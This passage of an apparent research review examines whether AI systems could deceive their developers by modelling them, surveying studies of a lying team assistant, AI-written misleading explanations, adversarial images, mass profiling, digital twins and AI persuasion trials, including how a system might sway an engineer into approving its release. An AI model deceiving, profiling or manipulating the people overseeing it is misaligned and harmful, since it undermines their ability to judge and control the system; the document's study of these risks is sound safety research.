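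| Task | People whose records trained the model | Model accuracy (per cent) | Effect of the discriminatory version | Effect of the helpful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 78 | 74 | Less fair | More accurate |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 80 | 79 | Less fair | More accurate |
| Is this text biased? | 72 | 65 | Less fair | More accurate |
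| Is this text toxic? | 42 | 76 | Weak evidence of less fair | No clear change |

Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing how often people made errors about each group, counting wrong "yes" answers, such as wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend, separately from wrong "no" answers. They report a clear effect on one of these two measures in each of the first three tasks. The helpful version probably failed on the toxicity task because people were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

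People rated the altered explanations about as highly as the ordinary ones for usefulness, transparency, trustworthiness and other qualities. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. This is a reasonable reading, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and someone who saw both side by side might have noticed a difference.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the human model contributed, because Li and Yin compared their altered explanations with ordinary ones but not with explanations that someone had slanted by hand towards the same decision. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) show in *When AI Persuades* that misleading explanations can work without a fitted model of people. They had a language model write explanations in a range of preset styles and tested them on more than 200 people. Participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations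 almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations sounded like an expert, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Searching a human model might still improve on these preset styles.

### An assistant that lies to its team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) put a deceptive AI assistant into teams whose members could talk to one another. Twenty-five teams of three students each answered 25 trivia questions. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided points among the team, including the assistant, according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points its members had given to whoever was right, and then saw the correct answer.

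For the first ten rounds, the assistant didn't lie and was right 75 per cent of the time. In the remaining 15, it could lie. When it did, it backed the wrong answer of the student who had been right most often so far, so a trusted teammate supported the lie. But each lie the team discovered would reduce the assistant's influence, so it needed a model of how trust changes to decide when lying was worthwhile.

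Twelve teams faced an assistant with a hand-built model based on psychological theory. In this model, a person's expected trust in a teammate, before an adjustment that makes each person's trust add up to 1, is

(1 + a × successes) / (2 + a × successes + b × failures),

where a and b set how strongly people react to right and wrong answers. With no experience of a teammate, trust starts at one half. The other 13 teams faced an assistant with a data-driven model, a small neural network fitted to how people had actually divided their points.

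The data-driven assistant clearly lowered its teams' scores. If its attack had no effect, a drop that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Teams with the hand-built model's assistant also scored lower, but a drop that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The difference between the two assistants was also larger than chance would easily explain. The data-driven model had also predicted much more accurately how teams it had not seen would divide their points. By one measure, the hand-built model's predictions were less accurate than assuming that everyone gets an equal share.

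The assistant with the more accurate model did more damage, as the theory predicts. However, the two assistants also differed in how they scored success and how many rounds ahead they planned, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference. Wrong answers alone would have done some of the damage, whatever their timing, but no team faced an assistant that lied at random for comparison.

These students did notice that something was wrong, and they gave steadily fewer points to the data-driven assistant's answers as the attack went on, but by then it had already made them lose points. Musaffar and colleagues also gave several language models the record of each game and asked them to divide the points. The lies lowered the language models' scores too, so letting another AI system decide whom to trust would not have solved the problem.

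### Pictures and brain activity

Research on perception uses the same kind of search with a different model of people. Neural networks that recognise objects in photographs share some features with human vision, so researchers can look for small changes to a picture that fool a network and then test whether the same changes fool people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on pictures altered to fool computer vision networks. They gave each of ten networks an added layer that blurred pictures somewhat as the eye does, then searched for changes that made the networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. People saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and had to say which animal it showed. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They also made more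 mistakes than on pictures with the same alteration applied upside down, which shows that the effect wasn't just due to a loss of picture quality. Given unlimited time, people generally recognised the altered pictures correctly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two almost identical versions of a picture, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. The search had altered one version to look more like a cat to a network, and the other to look more like something else. With the smallest alterations, people chose the intended version 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A network that had not been used in the search did so 85.3 per cent of the time. Across hundreds of people, the two-point shift was too consistent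 to be luck, but it would rarely change what any one person does.

A different choice of network produced much larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary networks with ones trained on altered pictures to make them harder to fool. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations designed using ordinary networks had hardly any effect on their choices. Alterations of the same size designed using the specially trained networks stopped people from naming the original animal about 90 per cent of the time. When these alterations were designed to make people see a particular animal, people named it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Misleading people as often as a similar network still required alterations about twice as strong.

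Both kinds of network recognised ordinary photographs, but only the practised networks were a good guide to how people would respond to altered photographs. This is direct evidence that a model of human choices can do well on familiar inputs and still be useless for a search. It is weaker evidence of deception, because a picture that a computer has altered until most people call it a cat may contain something that really looks like a cat. People who say "cat" would then be partly describing what is there.

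Some researchers fit their models to brain activity instead of choices. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to match the responses of face-sensitive brain cells in monkeys and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, though the alterations were clearly visible.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested subtler changes on three monkeys. On the first day they showed the monkeys a set of photographs and recorded the responses of about ten sites in a brain region involved in recognising objects. Overnight they fitted a model to the recordings and searched for alterations to new photographs that would raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. The next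 day, the nearly invisible alterations raised activity in the intended pattern by 2.7 standard deviations on average, well above the unintended changes. The model correctly ranked the patterns by how easy they would be to produce, but generally predicted larger effects than the researchers measured. The program that steered people between two squares also relied on a model of human choices that predicted the direction of the effect correctly but exaggerated its size.

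### From choices in games to beliefs people care about

Players of the game with two squares have no opinion beforehand about which square gives better rewards, and they lose almost nothing by being wrong. Li and Yin paid their participants $1.20, plus another dollar if they got more than 85 per cent of the answers right. People have much more reason to think carefully about their health, their vote or the safety of an AI system they are about to release, and they often start with firm views. Trials in which AI systems argue with people about politics or conspiracy theories are better evidence about such beliefs.

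The searches also covered few options. At each step, the program could choose among four ways of assigning rewards to the squares, or five sizes of repayment in the trust game, and the lying assistant could only lie or tell the truth. A few hundred people playing the same game repeatedly provided enough records to learn how such moves affect them. A message in ordinary language can take vastly more forms, and no comparable set of records exists for a decision a person makes only once.

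However, these programs had little information about the individual people they influenced. Dezfouli and colleagues used one network for all players of a game, and in the test with rare symbols the program had no information about the individual. Li and Yin used one model for everyone who did a task. A rough model of people in general was enough to shift simple choices, and none of these experiments measured how much a detailed model of one person would have added.

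People also seem easier to mislead on harder questions. The discriminatory explanations had their weakest effect on the toxicity task, where people were already good at judging. Fan and colleagues likewise found people more vulnerable on medium and hard questions than on easy ones. Deciding whether an untested AI system is safe is much harder than recognising an insult, so results from easy tasks may overstate how well protected experts are.

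Finally, people in the games quickly learned how things had turned out. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depended on immediate information about who was right, which real decisions often lack. Without that information, a deceiver would find it harder to correct a faulty model of its targets, but the targets would also lack the evidence that made the students suspicious.

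## How accurately present AI systems can model an individual

The programs in those experiments worked from models of people in general. Critch and Krueger's argument depends on a detailed model of a particular person, such as the engineer who decides whether to release a system. To build and use one, a system would have to collect facts about that person, predict how they would answer questions, and predict how a message would change their mind. Current systems are very good at collecting facts and moderately good at predicting answers. They have shown the least skill at predicting how a message will change someone's mind, which matters most for deception because a deceiver uses that prediction to choose its message.

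### Collecting facts and guessing hidden ones

Most people have had some privacy online because investigating them was not worth the cost. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) tested how far AI agents remove that protection. The paper's agent writes a dossier on a person using only sources that anyone can query online. It was compared with professional investigators on intrusive questions about volunteers' family, relationships and location.

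*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that three investigators and the agent worked on the same 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual professional tools and AI. After about four hours they scored 55 per cent on average, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78 per cent for $70. The sample was small, and the test covered only online research, so the investigators could not visit anyone or telephone the neighbours.

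The researchers also had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 people, at roughly $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. The 89 volunteers who read their own dossier to the end rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. The agent worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and included the house number. It uncovered an affair from the overlapping dates of two relationships.

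However, 爱范儿 reports that 97 per cent of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. In one case, a family had made a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent identified the cat as the volunteer's sister. A deceiver that relied on such a dossier might expose itself by asking about the supposed sister.

Planting false information seems to offer little protection. In a trial with one volunteer, the researchers thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements and changed details such as a birth year and home town on social media. The agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer was practising mild, deliberate obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5 per cent more on checking.

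Pseudonyms also protect people less than they used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to match accounts that belonged to the same person, for instance on LinkedIn and the forum Hacker News. At best, their method found 68 per cent of the true matches, with 90 per cent of its reported matches correct. The best method without language models found almost none at the same precision. An agent could therefore add opinions that someone has expressed only under a pseudonym to a dossier on them, and these may be more candid than the rest.

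A system has to guess some facts about a person from what they say. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this with a game in which players guess a hidden personal fact from a conversation. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), AISI's review of two years of its research, reports that people scored 53 per cent over 5,060 conversations. The best general-purpose models scored about 57 per cent, but an open model given extra training for the task scored up to 74 per cent. The conversations must have contained clues that people and general-purpose models missed, so tests of general-purpose models may underestimate what a system could infer after extra training.

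Giving a language model more information about someone can also make it overconfident. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 30 requests for advice on behalf of ten fictional people. Without background information, the models invented facts about the user in at most 1 per cent of responses. With a list of true facts, they did so in 3.7 to 11.7 per cent, and they also pointed out fewer of the relevant facts that were missing. Adding a list of the kinds of information that might be missing reduced the inventions to between 1.7 and 4 per cent. The study did not use the latest models or real users, but its results are a reason not to assume that a model with a lot of information about someone can model them accurately.

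### Predicting a person's answers

A digital twin is an AI model that receives data about one person and answers as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) did much to popularise the idea. Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. In the 2024 version, the twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

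Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, call that result encouraging but hard to assess without knowing how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. For a broader test, they gave each digital twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The questions had taken people nearly two and a half hours to answer. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, in which 1,784 of them took part, and asked the twins the new studies' questions as well. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

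| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (answers picked at random, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's full width. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did so relative to other twins. The twins' accuracy of 75 per cent is modest, since random answers get 63 per cent. Using a person's answers to more than two hours of questions made the twins barely more accurate than using a few demographic facts alone. It improved the correlation more, but the correlation was still weak.

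### Why the same twins can look good or bad

Suppose four people rate a statement from 1 to 7, and two different models each try to predict their ratings.

| | Ratings | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four people | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 4 | | |
| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Model B | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |

Model A predicts the group's average perfectly but can't distinguish between the four people, while model B gets the average wrong but ranks everyone correctly. Both models' predictions are off by one point on average, so they are equally accurate. A pollster would prefer model A, but someone looking for the most gullible of the four would prefer model B.

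Peng and colleagues' twins had some of model A's weakness. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own answers. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer was also only about as close to the true average as the average of ten people's answers would be.

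Correlations can also mislead, depending on whether researchers calculate them across questions or across people. Park and colleagues originally calculated them across questions for each person, which usually gives a higher figure. Nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others, so a digital twin that always gave the typical answer would correlate well with almost anyone across the questionnaire. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, so giving the typical answer doesn't raise the figure.

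Comparing twins with people's own consistency has a similar drawback, because a method that models no one can also score fairly high. In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised their study using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and tested it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Twins given both the interview and other survey answers matched the person's answer 72.8 per cent of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the twins did 92 per cent as well. Always choosing the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent as well as the people themselves.

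The revised results are still considerably better than those of Peng and colleagues. Demographic facts alone gave 60.4 per cent, so the richer information added 12 points. The new twins also agreed with the person they modelled more often than with a model given no information about that person, which reverses one of Peng and colleagues' main findings.

A better model may explain part of the improvement, but the questions probably matter too. When Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Many of their questions concerned material that participants had never seen, while the General Social Survey mostly asks about settled views and circumstances. Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interviews, yet they found that the interviews still contained the answer to about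 one question in ten and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that when an interview already contains the equivalent of an answer, the test measures retrieval instead of prediction.

Retrieval would still be useful to a deceiver, and it may need little material. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, leaving around 1,300 words per person, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. An engineer who worked with an AI system every day could easily write 1,300 words to it during a project.

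The twins did much worse at predicting what people would do with real money. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given survey data and a two-hour interview about the person's life and values were off by 0.29 on average. Twins given only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and guessing the average choice for every participant gave an error of 0.28, so the interview and survey data did not improve the predictions.

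### Predicting what a message will do

A digital twin that accurately predicts someone's opinions might still fail to predict what would change them. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, using data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who wanted to quit. Each smoker had rated ten messages, drawn at random from a set of 124, on content quality and on how much they would help with cravings and with quitting. Each twin received a smoker's profile and their ratings of seven messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three.

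On a five-point scale, the best twins predicted the exact rating 45 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on what the smoker was rating. Language models without the smoker's earlier ratings were right at most 39 per cent of the time. Seven past reactions to similar messages therefore gave the models useful information that age, smoking habits and motivation had not. When the researchers reduced the scale to positive, neutral and negative, the best twins were right 66 to 75 per cent of the time.

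It is less clear what the models learned from the seven ratings. Some people rate nearly every message highly, and seven ratings are enough to reveal this. A model of such a person that had learned only how generous they were would predict their ratings better, but it wouldn't help in choosing a message because it would predict high ratings for all of them. The accuracy figures don't distinguish this from knowledge of which messages suit which people.

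The ratings also don't directly measure whether people changed their minds, though Han and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of this kind are associated with later changes in beliefs, intentions and smoking. But these smokers already wanted to quit and were judging advice that was openly meant to help them. A deceiver would need to predict how someone reacts to a claim they have reason to doubt, from a source they may not trust, and people may not be able to say beforehand what would convince them.

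A particular weakness of twins is that they tend to reason too well, whereas systematic deception works on people who misjudge the sender or reason imperfectly. Peng and colleagues' twins displayed perfect knowledge where people made mistakes, and failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding an option to a menu changes people's preference between the others. They reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because they had seen the famous one in training. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that twins resembled *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory, more than real decision-makers. It suggests that training language models to be helpful and correct may suppress the intuitive errors that people make.

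Richer data and newer models have not fixed this. In Park and colleagues' economic games, adding interview and survey data did not make the digital twins any less excessively rational. When the researchers trained a smaller model on other participants' answers, it became too generous instead. Peng and colleagues' twins were also more inclined than the people they modelled to see technology as a safe tool under human control. If a twin of a sceptical engineer shared that bias, a system using it to plan a deception would overestimate how well its reassurances would work.

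Twins are better at predicting which interventions have larger average effects on people. Park and colleagues had both people and twins take part in five published experiments, including one on how a person's apparent intent affects the blame they receive. Effect sizes among twins with interview and survey data correlated 0.92 with those among people, although five experiments is a small sample. The effects were also larger among the twins, typically by a factor of 4.9. This exaggeration would not prevent a deceiver from picking the strongest of several messages, but it would make twins unreliable for judging whether that message was strong enough.

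The r in the earlier calculation of what fidelity is worth compares messages for a single person. It measures how well the model's ranking of messages matches how much each would really move that person. None of these correlations measures that. Peng and colleagues' 0.2 is a correlation across people on a single question, and Park and colleagues' 0.92 is a correlation across experiments on a whole group. A model could also achieve a fairly high r with no personal information, if some messages work better than others on nearly everyone. How much more persuasive a message becomes when the sender knows the recipient is best measured in randomised trials.

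Measuring r directly is difficult because a person can hear an argument for the first time only once. If a reassuring report convinces an engineer, nobody can observe what she would have believed had she read a different one instead. Researchers work around this by giving different messages to different groups and comparing the averages, which hides differences between individuals. A deceiver would face the same difficulty when training its model.

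## Randomised trials of persuasion with and without knowledge of the person

In a randomised trial of persuasion, chance decides which persuader or message each person gets. Researchers can measure how much personal information adds by giving an AI system information about some people and not others, then comparing how far the two groups' views move. AI systems have become very persuasive in such trials, but most of their persuasiveness seems to come from something other than knowledge of the person.

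### How persuasive AI systems are

In early trials, AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Five of the seven used GPT-4 or older models.

Newer AI systems have been much more persuasive than people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six models against people of increasing skill, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14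 minutes. The table shows how much further agreement moved after these conversations than after a non-political chat with an AI system.

| Persuader | Number | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
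| AI systems | 6 | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to spend about eight hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them argue against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. After eight hours with the tool, they were still about 4 points behind the AI.

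In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers and the model Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give Save the Children some or all of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI systems can also persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they submitted the form with their name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

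Most of the effect on opinions fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the trials against experts again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Fading would hamper an attempt to change a whole society's views, but it would be much less of an obstacle for a system that had to convince its developers only until they released it. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, so evidence from outside the laboratory is needed to establish how far such effects carry over.

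### Facts in large quantities

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited a version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI then lost its lead and moved people by the same amount as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

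The proposed explanation is that the AI normally makes far more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a total of only four or five. But they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. Slowing the AI also changed more than the number of claims, because participants enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood.

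An earlier and larger set of trials had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 2.3 points further than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two other instructions relied more on understanding the person: drawing out their views before arguing, and appealing to their moral values. Both did worse than the simple instruction to persuade.

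In these trials, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. This figure comes from comparing the eight instructions, which also differed in ways other than the number of claims they produced, so adding a claim to a conversation might have a larger or smaller effect than this.

A persuader can present someone with a lot of facts without knowing much about the person. In the trials against experts, the AI had a clear lead over human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, defined by demographics, politics and psychology. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who had relied on facts.

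Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their minds. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy let the model combine techniques as the conversation went on, which gave it a chance to adapt to the person, and raised signing by 23.7 points. That was only 2.5 points more than the best single technique, getting people to plan how they would act. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. Approving the release of an AI system is also an action, so trials that measure only opinions may be a poor guide to what would get developers to approve it.

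### Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

The more persuasive AI systems in these trials also tended to be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 per cent as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it became more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions.

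The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the later trials against experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were very bad at telling them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

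The evidence therefore suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. That would be enough for a deceiver, because it could invent claims when it didn't have enough true ones. Developers can run their own tests, so they are in a better position than these participants, who had fifteen minutes to deal with a stream of claims.

### What information about the person adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information, comparing each with the same kind of AI persuader without it:

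- They gave the model the person's initial rating of the issue and a short explanation of it in the person's own words.
- They trained models on successful conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating and explanation and nine further facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
- They gave the same information to a second model that chose which reply to send.

On average, personalisation moved people 0.43 points further (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. An average conversation moved people 9.4 points, so the effect of personalisation was about a twentieth as large, or about the same as that of one or two extra claims.

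The third method comes closest to the search that Critch and Krueger described. Its second model was a human model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how a person's belief would change after each possible reply. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction.

Even without personal information, this search made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive. It made a small model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may be too alike for a search to help much. Searching with a model of people in general therefore helped in some cases, and telling that model about the individual added little.

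The AI persuaders without personal information still talked to each person for about seven turns and could respond to whatever the person revealed. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a persuader gained from receiving information in advance, not from working out the person's views during the conversation.

### A much-quoted figure that seems to show more

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some of the persuaders facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. They reported that this personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent.

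As Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, the 81.2 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human persuader without it. It therefore combines the effects of replacing a person with an AI system and of providing the information. The figure is also easy to misread because it describes odds. Compared with an even match, in which each persuader does better half the time, odds 81.2 per cent higher mean that GPT-4 did better 64.4 per cent of the time.

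*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) describes the figure as GPT-4's gain from being told about its opponents, but the figure comes from a different comparison. The paper also mentions that GPT-4 without personal information did better than people, though not by a statistically clear margin. A clear result with the information and an unclear one without it do not establish that the information made the difference, because the two effects might be similar in size.

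### Mixed results for donations, advertising and body signals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared tailored appeals with general ones. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six short posts from cancer charities, written by people or GPT-4.5, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts addressed everyone, some addressed the reader's combination of age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some addressed a mismatched combination. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might get a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

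In the first experiment, posts tailored to the reader's group raised no more than general posts. In the second, they raised 13.7 per cent of the bonus, against 11.1 per cent for general posts. Better tailoring by the AI can't explain the change, because the second experiment reused the AI's posts from the first. The human-written posts were new, and their writers had tailored them to people like themselves, but the data don't clearly show that tailoring helped the human posts more than the AI posts.

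Tailoring posts to the wrong person had a clearer effect, making them less persuasive. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of the AI's general posts at 4.94 on a seven-point scale, its correctly tailored posts at 4.93, and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55. A persuader with an unreliable model of its target might therefore do better to send everyone the same message.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that AI advertisements tailored to a reader's personality did about as well as human-written ones, and were preferred 51.1 per cent of the time. In a second study, AI advertisements that used general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, were preferred to human-written ones 59.1 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that AI systems are better at general persuasion than at tailoring, but the evidence is weak because the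 two studies used different participants and advertisements, and neither compared tailored advertisements directly with general ones.

The largest apparent benefit comes from a study of only 24 people, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Participants wore a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of those conversations, compared with 26 per cent of the others. When participants did not know about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot with sensor data as 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

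However, Wei and colleagues instructed only the version of the chatbot with sensor data to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. That version also asked fewer questions. The study did not test an equally assertive chatbot without sensors, which might have done just as well.

Two further studies show that personalised messages don't always persuade, and that the effect of personal information can be hard to isolate. Dalmiere and colleagues used their 835 participants' profiles to personalise every AI-written text, yet GPT-4's texts moved people no further than neutral ones. A much smaller model moved people further after training on persuasive arguments than it had before. Timm and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini combine personalised arguments with invented statistics in live debates with 33 people. It had a 51 per cent chance of shifting someone's position, against 32 per cent for a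 human-written text. But unlike the text, the debates were interactive and used both personal details and false statistics, so it is unclear which of these helped.

### A game in which knowing the person matters

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the right message depends on what the target knows and wants. The persuader and the target exchange messages about three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal affects three things. In a scenario about AI policy, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target does not know four of them.

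The persuader wants the target to choose A. The target initially prefers C, but would prefer B if it had all the facts. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and not the others that matter. In one example, the target values safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader points out that A would speed up development and that C would reduce safety, and the target switches to A. The target would have chosen B if the persuader had added that B would increase both speed and trust. A persuader can therefore succeed using only true statements and still leave the target with the false belief that A is best.

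In the first experiment, Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The target was a simple bot that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to ask.

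In the second experiment, people played the targets, using values the researchers assigned them. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader's information about the target | o3 (per cent) | Human persuaders (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Provided | 65 | 22 |
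| Rational bot | Had to ask | 6 | 29 |
| People with assigned values | Provided | 66 | 35 |
| People with assigned values | Had to ask | 51 | 34 |
| People with their own values | Provided | 94 | 54 |
| People with their own values | Had to ask | 43 | 37 |

A persuader that revealed facts at random would succeed at most about one time in ten. Against the bot, o3 did no better than this when it had to learn about its target by asking questions, but it succeeded in 65 per cent of games when it was given a description of the target. When they had to ask, human persuaders asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game against 4.7) and revealed fewer than half as many facts (2.5 against 5.3). Revealing too many facts could lead the bot to choose B.

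Human targets were much easier for o3 to persuade than the bot was. In the second experiment, when o3 lacked the information, it asked humans fewer than one question every two games and still succeeded half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the bot in only 2 per cent of those games.

The human targets had not reasoned badly, since their choices served them at least as well as the bot's would have in every game, and better in 19 per cent. People sometimes agreed to the persuader's proposal when it looked as good as their own favourite, whereas the bot always stuck with its first choice. People may also have made up for o3's lack of questions by volunteering what they wanted. Some of o3's success therefore came from people's cooperation, and an uncooperative engineer might not help it in the same way.

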